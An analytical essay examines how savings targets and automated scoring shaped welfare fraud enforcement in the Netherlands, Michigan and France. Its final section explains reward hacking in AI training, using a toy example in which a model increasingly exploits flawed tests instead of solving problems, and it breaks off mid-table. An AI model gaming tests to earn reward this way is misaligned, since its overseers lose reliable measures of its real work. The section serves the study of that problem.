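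The evidence on the fourth question is incomplete. If staff always counted missing papers as wrong claims, the labels were a poor measure from the beginning, even without pressure on them. Goodhart's law would still apply if selection made them worse. A model that looks for claims likely to be marked wrong will select more people who are unlikely to answer letters, so a "wrong" label could be less reliable among the highest-scoring claims than among claims chosen at random. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, with labeling errors in place of random noise. The office had a random sample of claims that could be used to test this, but no published analysis compares the share of corrections that were justified in each group.

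Removing the model would probably have changed who was checked more than how staff treated them. Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that staff were harsher on claims selected by the model than on claims from other checks. The office was examining its own conduct, though two outside professors reviewed the work, and its main comparison group was people it had also considered high-risk, so the finding does not show that either group was treated fairly. The model also involved a limited number of people, selecting 20,022 for checks on their childcare allowance from 2014 to 2019. By January 2024, the recovery operation had recognised 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal, which is a high proportion of those selected but a small part of the more than 43,000 people the state has since recognised.

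## Dutch full repayment and group-wide stops of childcare allowance

The risk model never selected most of the parents whom the Dutch state has recognised as victims. Much of the worst harm came from two practices that an office with paper files could have followed. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance when parents could not account for a small part of the cost. It also stopped payments to all clients of a suspected childcare agency before checking them individually.

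### What a missing €300 could cost

The allowance covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest as a personal contribution. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid the full cost lost the allowance for the entire year. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, gave an example in an April 2019 lecture, which the House of Representatives inquiry reprints. He took it from a real case and simplified the figures slightly. A family received €10,000 in allowance and passed all of it on to the childcare provider. Its personal contribution was €1,300, but it could prove that it had paid only €1,000 of that.

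| Possible response to the missing €300 | Calculation | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaim the missing contribution | €1,300 − €1,000 | €300 |
| Reduce the allowance in line with the costs paid | €10,000 × 300 ÷ 11,300 | About €265 |
| Apply the all-or-nothing rule | The whole allowance | €10,000 |

The family had already spent the €10,000 on childcare, as intended. The poorest parents, who received the most, also faced the largest demands. Paying the missing amount years later did not help. In 2013 the highest administrative court held that a parent's contributions for 2008 and 2009, paid only in 2013, came too late to count. Under the same rule, a family could also lose the allowance over a missing signature or a contract without an hourly rate.

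In a case with an even smaller gap, a parent could show payments of €11,775.56 for childcare that cost €11,891 in 2013. The authority set the allowance for the whole year at zero because of the remaining €115.44, less than 1 percent of the cost. The court overturned that decision in April 2019 because the difference was so small, but it left the rule in place.

A large debt could also lead officials to refuse a parent the usual repayment plan, which took account of income and ended after two years. If they thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence, the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or about €417 a month in Scheltema's example. Parents who fell behind could lose their car or their home. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. The government later examined a random sample and concluded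 that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria.

An internal memo of February 2016 proposed labeling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance as acting in bad faith, without individual checks, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. It is unclear whether officials adopted the proposal. If they did, a small shortfall could have been treated as evidence of bad faith, because the all-or-nothing rule could turn a €300 gap into a €10,000 debt.

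### How the rule lasted for ten years

Parliament never voted for the full-repayment rule. The Childcare Act makes the allowance depend on the parents' means and the cost of childcare, and does not prescribe what should happen if they pay only part of that cost. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, which took effect in 2005, is stricter and requires people to repay in full whatever a recalculation shows they owe. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office had to process cases mechanically and exceptions would slow it down. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add such a clause but never put it to a vote.

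The all-or-nothing rule dates from 2009. The tax authority was investigating several childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, that offered parents "free" care. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had paid no contribution. He recommended assessing each case and setting a lower allowance, though he thought the stricter reading could be argued. The authority chose the stricter reading without consulting ministers and set out to have the courts confirm it. It is unclear who made this decision.

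The Council of State confirmed the rule in rulings from 2011 onwards, and the authority extended it from unpaid contributions to clerical errors. The authority and the court could then each cite the other to justify the rule. In a case decided in June 2016, the authority argued that the law gave it no room to consider what a parent had already paid, and the court agreed. Officials had meanwhile told ministers that the court's rulings left them no alternative. Two law professors who assisted the inquiry disagreed about how firmly the rulings bound the authority. Marseille was convinced that the court would have accepted a more proportionate approach if the authority had adopted one early on. Zijlstra thought this conceivable but unlikely. The authority did not try such an approach, so the question remains open.

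Several people in government tried to soften the rule. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, wanted parents in the De Appelbloesem case to repay only their missing contributions. Officials gave him a detailed plan on 17 December. Two days later the Council of State upheld full repayment in a case of this kind, and in February 2013 his officials advised him to demand full repayment, which he agreed to do. Parents affected by the case wrote to Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, about demands ranging from just over €8,000 to more than €30,000.

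The benefits office itself made the next attempt. In September 2014, its managers decided that they could award part of an allowance in such cases, and the tax authority then asked the Ministry of Social Affairs to support a change in the law. Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, had wondered in the margin of a memo why parents had to repay the whole amount. He promised to telephone Asscher if the ministry refused. Its officials refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, and he never made the call. Asscher testified that he never received the proposal.

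Wiebes returned to the subject in January 2016, when the case concerned parents who had used another childcare organization, De Parel. He called a meeting with the officials handling the case and heard what he later described as "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents. He left convinced that the parents were malicious, an impression he no longer holds. Parliament then rejected a motion that would have limited repayment to the missing contributions for De Parel parents who had been victims of the organization's fraud.

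In October 2019, after the scandal had become public, two state secretaries decided to introduce proportionate awards. Two weeks later, on 23 October, the Council of State abandoned its earlier rulings and held that the Childcare Act allowed a partial allowance, citing the severe financial consequences for families. Marseille welcomed the result but criticized the reasoning, because he thought the court should have admitted that its previous reading of the act was wrong. The court apologized to parents in 2021, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*.

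### Stopping payments to a whole group

The second practice put pressure on childcare agencies through their clients. The CAF team had no power to stop an allowance, so it sent its recommendations to the benefits office. Until mid-2016, the office often responded with what it called a soft stop. It set a date on which the allowances of all of an agency's clients would end, and parents had until then to prove they were entitled to the money. They had to supply many documents, which staff examined with zero tolerance for mistakes.

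The best-known case is CAF 11, which began with two reports in 2011 from a municipal health service about a childminding agency called Dadim. The CAF team visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, managers at the benefits office decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. One of them, who also worked for the CAF team, issued the order on a form that did not give adequate reasons. Investigators did not visit the agency until late May. They then discussed the case with the fiscal investigation service and prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim.

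In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and found that in almost every case the benefits office had confirmed its decision to stop their childcare allowance and demanded repayment for 2012, 2013 and 2014. From September 2014 the parents could not reapply. Many objected, but the office had not told them which documents were missing or wrong, so they had little idea what to argue.

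Senior officials knew that group stops would hit innocent people. In February 2014, Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the tax authority, told colleagues that the clients in a CAF case were 80 percent "bad" and 20 percent "good". If that were right, some 60 of about 302 parents had done nothing wrong. Blokpoel later testified that he had no particular evidence for the percentages and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer too. The head of the authority, Peter Veld, accepted the approach. The managers agreed to raise the problem with politicians, but the item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not remember anyone telling him about it.

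Later presentations about De Parel, which officials probably gave to Wiebes, put the share of parents with no right to an allowance at 87 percent, even after objections. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had paid for nearly all the childcare could also have "no right" to an allowance, so the figure does not measure how many parents were dishonest and cannot confirm Blokpoel's guess. The authority could have learned more by checking a small random sample of an agency's clients before it stopped everyone's payments, if staff distinguished invented childcare from an incomplete file.

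Also in February 2014, the managers lowered the threshold for stopping an allowance from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits office, explained that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud, which he believed was very widespread. Safeguards were weak at the time. Staff did not send reminders for missing documents in these cases, and the people who handled objections were not independent of those who had made the original decisions.

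The two practices could also make each other worse. One CAF 11 parent had paid for her childcare from January to August 2014. The office then stopped her allowance, and she did not pay the full cost for the rest of the year. It argued that she had therefore lost her right to the allowance for the earlier months too. In March 2017 the Council of State rejected this argument because the stop had been unlawful. It presented the ruling as an exception for unlawful stops, so other parents still had to prove a full year's payments.

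Within a week of the ruling, Sandra Palmen, then the benefits office's technical coordinator and later the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted reprehensibly and advising it to compensate the parents. Blankestijn testified that the managers did not discuss the substance of the memo. They continued to ask parents for documents one case at a time, and the CAF 11 parents received no compensation until December 2019, when the office paid 280 of the 287.

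### Whether the savings target explains the two practices

The dates make it very unlikely that the savings target was the original cause. The authority chose the all-or-nothing rule four years before the business case of August 2013, and it had already stopped and checked allowances in groups at agencies it suspected. Reclaimed money also did not count towards the yield. The managers who had to meet the target tried to relax the rule in 2014, which suggests they did not value it as a source of savings.

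The authority gave a different reason for the rule when the Council of State asked in 2019 why the consequences had to be so severe. It said that parents would otherwise overstate their costs and gamble on escaping a check. Suppose a family entitled to €10,000 claims €11,000 and has a one in ten chance of being caught. If officials merely correct the claim, the family gains €900 on average by cheating. If it loses the whole allowance when caught, it ends up €100 worse off on average than if it had claimed honestly. This argument makes sense for people who cheat on purpose, but not for a parent who loses a receipt or misunderstands the rules, because that parent is not gambling. The court accepted that prevention mattered but found that it could not justify refusing the entire allowance.

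The rule may nevertheless have helped the office meet its target when staff checked current claims, even if nobody adopted it for that purpose. If staff found that €400 of a €4,000 claim was wrong before making the first payment, a proportionate correction would add €200 to the yield under the assumptions of the business case, while refusing the whole claim would add €2,000. Group stops also blocked future payments, but CAF investigations were not among the measures in the business case.

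Budget pressure plausibly influenced the authority's strict reading, even though the 2013 target can be ruled out as a motive. Spending on the childcare allowance had already alarmed the government. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the state spent €0.5 billion more on it in 2007 than the €1.6 billion budgeted, and expected the annual overspend to reach about €1.2 billion by 2011. The Ministry of Education, then responsible for childcare, feared it would have to take the money from schools and universities. Much of the growth was in childminding, including arrangements in which grandparents or neighbors were paid to look after children. Some of these arrangements were legal, but the government regarded them as improper use. The authority adopted its strict reading in 2009 while investigating this sector, although its stated concern was fraud.

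Financial pressure grew after 2010. The new coalition counted on saving €180 million through stricter action against fraud before it had worked out how to do so, much as the Australian government later budgeted for Robodebt savings that it did not know how to collect lawfully. The cabinet also cut the tax authority's annual budget by €172.5 million, bringing its total required cuts to €395 million, and the benefits office received no extra staff. An office in that position has an obvious reason to prefer methods that leave parents to prove their claims. The inquiry concluded that budget cuts, rigid financial limits and perverse incentives all hardened the policy on fraud. This convincingly describes the conditions in which officials worked, but it covers all of social security and does not establish that savings determined the use of full repayment and group-wide stops.

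Political pressure was more directly connected to the group-wide stops. In June 2013 Weekers visited the benefits office and told staff that, for him, "enough is enough". Mark Rutte, then prime minister, later conceded that his ministerial committee's emphasis on fighting fraud might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries. In 2014 Asscher approved a Ministry of Social Affairs project to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose records contained errors. The ministry knew beforehand that about 80 percent of the agencies did not have timesheets. Asscher said he had not understood that repayment would be used against the agencies, although the project plans described this.

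On the four-question test, the authority had a choice between full and proportionate repayment, and between individual checks and group stops. But the evidence does not show that it compared these options by the savings they produced. The outcomes that mattered most were its court victories, which encouraged it to apply the all-or-nothing rule more widely. Goodhart's law also describes the rule poorly, because a complete set of receipts was never a reliable measure of whether a family had used and paid for childcare. The way the practices ended is further evidence that they did not depend on the target. The benefits office was still monitoring the yield when it changed its method for group stops in 2016. It stopped monitoring the yield in early 2019 but continued to apply the all-or-nothing rule until that October.

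## Michigan and France: an agency that collected penalties and a model trained on overpayments

The Australian and Dutch cases combined automated checks with pressure to save money, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The two are easier to separate in Michigan and France. In Michigan, a state agency collected penalties from people its computer system had identified as fraudsters, and the main known error was simple arithmetic. In France, the family benefits agency uses a statistical model fitted to past overpayments to choose which households to check, so a sum of money is part of what the software predicts.

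### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency*, the system cost $47 million, and nobody verified its fraud findings until August 2015. The agency also used it to look for fraud in claims going back to 2007. In a court hearing described in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the state acknowledged that this period included the recession, when unusually many people had claimed benefits.

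The most common known error resembles Robodebt's. Unemployment benefit depends on weekly earnings, but the agency had wage totals for whole quarters and averaged them across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims $300 a week for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her $7,800 in wages averages $600 a week over the 13 weeks. If a week with $600 of earnings rules out any benefit, she appears to have claimed $2,100 while working.

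Under Robodebt, she would have received a demand for $2,100 and perhaps a 10 percent penalty. Michigan treated cases like hers as fraud and could charge a 400 percent penalty, the highest in the United States. At that rate, she would owe $2,100 plus an $8,400 penalty, or $10,500. Fraud requires intent, which a gap between two income figures cannot establish, even if both figures are right.

Accused claimants had a chance to respond, but a poor one. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, describes a questionnaire that could lead claimants to incriminate themselves. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did not pay could lose part of their wages or their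 tax refunds. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that she simply got a bill in the mail for almost $9,000. The agency later cleared her.

### The error rate with and without staff

In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 93 percent were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). The state auditor had already found that only 8 percent of appealed findings were upheld. Appeals are not a representative sample, but the agency's own review gave almost the same result. Some of the claimants wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

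The agency then turned to about 28,000 findings in which staff had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages.

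Staff may have caught many of the errors that the computer alone let through, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. But even with staff involved, almost half of the fraud accusations were wrong, which is still a disaster. The Michigan League for Public Policy reasonably concluded that the problem was structural as well as technical. Involving staff did not fix the bad rule, just as doing Robodebt's averaging by hand did not make it accurate.

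### The fund that received the penalties

The penalties went into the agency's contingent fund, which consisted mostly of fines from fraud cases. A press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database says the fund's balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million by late 2016. In December 2016 the state legislature passed a bill that used $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. By then the agency had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people, about $2,100 each.

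These figures have led some people to conclude that the state wanted the false findings. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A gang of thieves not a metaphor* (2016), a blog post, argues that such a high error rate looks less like a programming mistake than a deliberate design to fight every claim, and notes how effectively the system generated fines. This argument infers intent from results, but the fund would grow whether officials set out to make money from false accusations or carelessly adopted a bad rule that carried a huge penalty. The balance also started rising from its 2011 level two years before MiDAS went live, so the period doesn't allow a clean comparison.

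The public argument for intent relies on the fund's growth. Better evidence would be a memo that set an income goal for the fund, or a change to the matching rules after penalty income fell short of expectations. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a full audit of the fund, which would at least have shown how much of the money came from automatic findings.

According to Government Technology, records released under Michigan's freedom of information law show that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. The state refused to say how or why the false accusations had happened. The delay could reflect a financial motive, since an agency that earns money from its mistakes has less reason to look for them. It could also reflect ordinary bureaucratic neglect, since the Dutch and Australian agencies ignored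 warnings about practices that earned them little or no money.

Steve Gray exposed the scandal as an advocate for claimants and became director of the agency in 2019. He told Bridge Michigan that the low share of unemployed people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". That share fell from 40 to 27 percent by 2019. If Gray was right, the aim was to pay out less in benefits, and the penalties were secondary. But in 2011 the state had also passed laws restricting eligibility, so the fall can't be attributed to the software alone.

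The lawsuits did not establish the agency's motive. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people whose money the agency had taken could seek damages for a breach of due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. The ruling concerned whether such a remedy existed, and a settlement does not require anyone to explain the agency's actions.

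### Applying the test to Michigan

Like Robodebt's calculation, the averaging rule was not an optimizer. The state did not fully explain the system, so this conclusion does not extend to all of its code.

Officials could have verified findings, asked employers for weekly wages, or left old claims alone. They could have compared these options by the penalty income each produced, but there is no proof that they did. On the third question, the six-year search through old claims looks most like the behavior of an agency seeking more revenue. But it counts as optimizing only if the agency searched because of earlier returns, and an agency with a new fraud detector has an obvious non-financial reason to try it on old files.

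Later events show that the agency could give up the penalty income. After August 2015 it kept MiDAS but required staff to make the fraud findings. In a reply to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reported that in 2018 it opened 4,506 cases in a class that often involves deliberate misstatement and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties, about $8 per case. In 2019 it opened 7,782 and imposed $372,250, about $48 per case. The maximum penalties have also fallen. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* lists them as 100 percent of the overpayment for a first case and 150 percent for a second. Penalty income did not keep the automatic findings in place once they had become a scandal, just as Robodebt's losses did not end that scheme.

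Nobody has shown that penalty income was ever a fair measure of fraud, so Goodhart's law is hard to apply. The same problem arises with Robodebt's averaged debts.

The Michigan case therefore shows that an agency can falsely accuse people on a huge scale, and profit from it, without software that learns, though it doesn't establish that the profit caused the accusations. The financial incentive is clearest in the 400 percent penalty, which turned every dollar of wrongly alleged overpayment into a demand for five dollars, four of them as a fine.

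### What the French model learned to predict

The French agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), oversees 101 local offices that pay family, housing, disability and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. CNAF has scored households for risk since 2010. The model in use since January 2026 is the latest of several, and CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how it was built.

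Each year staff check about 6,000 randomly chosen households. CNAF used two years of these checks, 12,000 files in all, to fit the new model. It marked a file as a positive example if it contained a total overpayment of at least €600 that had lasted for at least six months, and 18 percent of the files did. (Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, a study of the older models, describes the €600 as a monthly amount, but CNAF's note makes it a total.)

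The size of an overpayment therefore affected the training target only as a threshold. Overpayments of €600 and €15,000 received the same label, and one of €590 did not count. The model does not estimate how much money a check will bring in or account for the cost of the check. Money owed to a household doesn't count either, however large the sum.

CNAF gives practical reasons for these choices. Overpayments are more common than underpayments, and about 60 percent of them are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. The six-month minimum excludes mistakes that would probably have been corrected anyway. An earlier manual, obtained by Le Monde and cited by Lighthouse Reports, justified the target as "neither too rare nor too frequent" and said it covered 98 percent of fraudulent payments. CNAF examined alternatives for the 2026 model and kept the same target.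 Inflation has reduced the value of €600 since 2018, so the target now includes more people.

Because of the €600 threshold, training would favor higher scores for households with larger benefits even if every household were equally likely to make a mistake. A household that wrongly receives €80 a month takes eight months to reach the threshold. One that wrongly receives €600 a month reaches it in the first month, although the overpayment must still last six months to count.

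### What raises the score

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up a weight for each of a household's characteristics to get a total *s*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). The odds are the chance that the household has a large overpayment divided by the chance that it does not. Each characteristic multiplies the odds by a number called an odds ratio, and a ratio above 1 raises the score.

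CNAF fitted two models. One covers the months before the government began filling in people's income declarations from payroll data, and the other covers the months since. A household's score weights each model by the number of months it covers, until the older model drops out in March 2027. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief by a digital rights group that is suing CNAF, takes the following odds ratios from the published documentation.

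| Characteristic | Before pre-filled declarations | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income (RSA) in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
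| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a household would have an 18 percent risk without any of these characteristics, or odds of about 0.22 (0.18 / 0.82). If it draws €300 a month of in-work benefit and €700 a month in total, the older model multiplies those odds by 2.7 and by 1.5, raising them to 0.89 and the risk to about 47 percent. If instead it earns twice the minimum wage, the risk falls to about 10 percent.

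CNAF's main explanation is that RSA and the in-work benefit depend on income that people declare every three months, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports this reasoning along with the objection that people who need these benefits are poor, so the poor end up under closer scrutiny. Both can be true, because a model can correctly identify a complicated benefit as a source of errors and still direct home visits at the people least able to cope with them.

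Lighthouse Reports analyzed the source code of an older model, used from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 variables, and found that disability benefits, divorce and low disposable income all raised the score. A household's score could rise from 0.52 to above 0.6, roughly the level at which checks became likely, because it had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier. These calculations used hypothetical profiles, and some combinations of characteristics may be rare. CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the agency had never audited any of its models for discrimination.

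For the 2026 version, CNAF removed nationality, sex, address, previous checks and most data about how people contact the agency. It considered including receipt of disability benefits as a variable but decided against it because it did not predict enough. The effects of a removed variable can persist, as they did with nationality in the Dutch model. According to La Quadrature du Net, an internal CNAF study from October 2025 found that single mothers and households with a partner from outside the European Union were still overrepresented among the highest 5 percent of scores. CNAF argued in court that the study was not reliable enough to prove discrimination.

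### How much the model decides

CNAF's reply to its critics, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), stresses that a person decides whether to open a check and that the model is behind less than 1 percent of all checks. The percentage is correct but not very informative, because 92 percent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data with other public bodies. The model was the source of 166,000 checks, including 46 percent of all checks made by home visit or office meeting. It ranks files by score, and staff check almost all of those in the top 1 percent, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee quoted in La Quadrature du Net's brief.

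CNAF gave Lighthouse Reports results for more than 700,000 checks that the previous model had prompted since 2019. In 35 percent of them, the household had to repay something. Repayments totaled about €604 million, an average of €821 per check, including those that found nothing. In 17 percent of the checks, CNAF owed the household money.

At least 89 percent of the selected households had a score of 0.6 or more. If the scores were accurate probabilities, more than half of the checks should have found a large, lasting overpayment, but only 35 percent led to any repayment. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law could explain some of this gap. Other possible explanations are that the scores rank households well without being accurate as probabilities, and that the random checks used for training are more thorough than ordinary ones.

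### Recovery goals and the choice of cases

The model's training target does not show what the state demands of CNAF. The agency publicizes its results in money, reporting €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but a published total isn't a recovery goal. Checks prompted by the model found 26 percent of the fraud detected in 2024, and other kinds of checks found the rest. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, describes a strong political push for benefit agencies to use algorithms. Showing that a recovery goal shaped the model would require evidence of the sum the state had asked for and of a decision about the model made because CNAF missed it.

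CNAF does not appear to have used the model simply to recover more money. It carried out 254,158 checks based on the scores in 2021 and 166,000 in 2024, about a third fewer. It attributes the model's replacement mainly to changes in benefit rules and a new ethical policy. However, CNAF expects pre-filled declarations to make many older checks unnecessary and wants to move some of the staff this frees to checks chosen by the model. If the number of these checks rises again, the reason may therefore be available staff time rather than a shortfall in recoveries.

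CNAF also has a measure of success that its choice of cases can't easily distort. An annual random sample is used to estimate errors among all recipients, and the national audit court examines this estimate closely when it certifies the accounts. Ray and Dessigny's parliamentary report, *Les indus et erreurs de la Caisse nationale des allocations familiales*, describes persistently high overpayments and weaknesses in those accounts. Pressure to lower the estimated error rate differs from pressure to recover a sum, because preventing a mistake lowers the rate but recovers nothing. The Dutch benefits office was measured by yield, so prevention made it look worse.

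### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organizations led by La Quadrature du Net asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end the scoring, after CNAF had ignored their request to stop. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). CNAF published the new model's source code that month but, according to Clubic, has withheld the training data.

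The organizations argue that the score is in effect an automated decision, which European data protection law restricts, and that it discriminates against poor people, single parents and foreigners. They rely on a European ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision if it strongly affects what happens next. CNAF replies that the score produces no decision until a staff member opens a check. It also told the court that its selection tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on those with no income. In an opinion quoted in Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, the ombudsman largely sided with the organizations and found that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established.

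The case was still pending at the end of January 2026, and the coalition expected a public hearing in the spring, according to a statement published by the trade union federation Solidaires (2026).

### Applying the test to France

As in the Netherlands, the procedure that fitted the weights was an optimizer, but the finished model is not. CNAF freezes the model for several years and does not update it with the results of the checks that the model prompts. This rules out the kind of feedback that may have distorted the Dutch model, whose training examples included people already under suspicion, but it also means the model can become badly out of date. The previous version used data from 2015 to 2017 and stayed in use until the end of 2025, through reforms of the in-work benefit and housing benefit.

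CNAF's officials chose the target, the variables and the number of checks, and preferred a model that was good at finding large overpayments. They therefore had options and a score for comparing them. There is little evidence that results on that score changed their later decisions, because the model's replacement in 2026 followed new rules and years of criticism.

The answer to the fourth question is mixed. The model's target was a reasonable measure of overpayment, with labels from random checks, and nothing suggests that pressure to find overpayments made those labels worse. But CNAF says its goal is to pay the right amount, and a quarter of the money it corrected in 2024 was owed to recipients. The target excluded underpayments from the beginning, so Goodhart's law does not describe this gap. The exclusion may also have had little effect on the search for underpayments, since random checks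 in 2016 and 2017 found them in about 15 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent of the cases the model selected.

France shows that software fitted to a money-related target can concentrate checks on poor households even if nobody adjusts it to collect more. A model trained to predict overpayments of any size would probably still give high scores to people whose benefits depend on frequent declarations. The obvious alternative is random selection. According to ethics committee minutes from November 2025, published by CNAF, the Council of Europe has favored this since 2017 and the agency will find the debate hard to avoid. Random checks would spread the burden evenly across recipients, but with the same number of staff they would probably find fewer large overpayments. About 82 percent of the randomly checked households in the training data had none.

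## What optimizes what in AI training

The French and Dutch models learned from labels that staff had already attached to files. Companies also train language models on existing material, mostly text, but then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. That score is the reward in "reward hacking".

### How a reward changes a model

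A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible output. Reinforcement learning adjusts them in a cycle that developers repeat many times.

1. The model attempts a task, usually several times. It might write eight versions of a program.
2. A reward function gives each attempt a number.
3. An algorithm changes the parameters slightly, so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
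4. The changed model makes the next attempts.

The reward is usually a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. A program can run the tests, but helpfulness is harder to score. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward.

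An invented example shows how the cycle can go wrong. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a hard programming problem 98 percent of the time, and 20 percent of these attempts pass the tests. The other 2 percent of the time, it exploits a flaw in the tests, which works 90 percent of the time but doesn't solve the problem. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each approach's share by 1 plus its average reward (1.2 for honest attempts, 1.9 for exploits), then rescales the two shares to total 100 percent.

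| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the flaw | Attempts that pass | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% | 7% |
| 15 | 95% | 87% | 1% |

The average reward quadruples while the model almost stops solving problems. The calculation doesn't require the model to know what a reward is or to want one. If the problems were easy enough that honest attempts also passed 90 percent of the time, both approaches would grow at the same rate and exploits would stay at 2 percent.

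Something similar happens in real training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models with automatically checked rewards and recorded the true reward separately. When cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in two of the models and fell in two others.

### Three layers

AI training has three possible optimizers. The developer chooses the tasks, the reward and the length of training. The training algorithm searches for parameters that earn more reward. The trained model chooses actions during a task, and it may or may not choose them to raise a score.

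Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the reward because the training algorithm selects models by how they perform and does not write an objective into them.

A model can therefore earn a lot of reward without aiming at it. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. For example, an agent that learned to eat pizza because pizza brought reward would qualify only if it would reliably give up the pizza to get the reward alone. The essay argues that the usual training methods, which reinforce whatever the model did before a reward, do not generally produce reward optimizers.

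### What happens when training pushes too hard

The classic experiment on the second layer is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used models far weaker than today's. They wanted to measure how performance on the true goal changes as training raises a proxy score. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges.

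This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth by definition. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then trained a language model to score well with one of these proxies and scored its answers with the gold model as training went on.

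The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

*R*(*d*) = *d* (*α* − *β* log *d*)

- *R* is the average gold score, set to zero for the model before reinforcement learning. One unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.
- *d* measures how far training has moved the model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which one calculates by taking answers from the trained model, finding the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was at the start, and averaging.
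- *α* (alpha) determines how much the gold score gains at first.
- *β* (beta) determines how quickly those gains fade.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The published values of *α* and *β* vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data. This illustration uses *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and a proxy score of 1.2 times *d*.

| Distance *d* | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
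| 2 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
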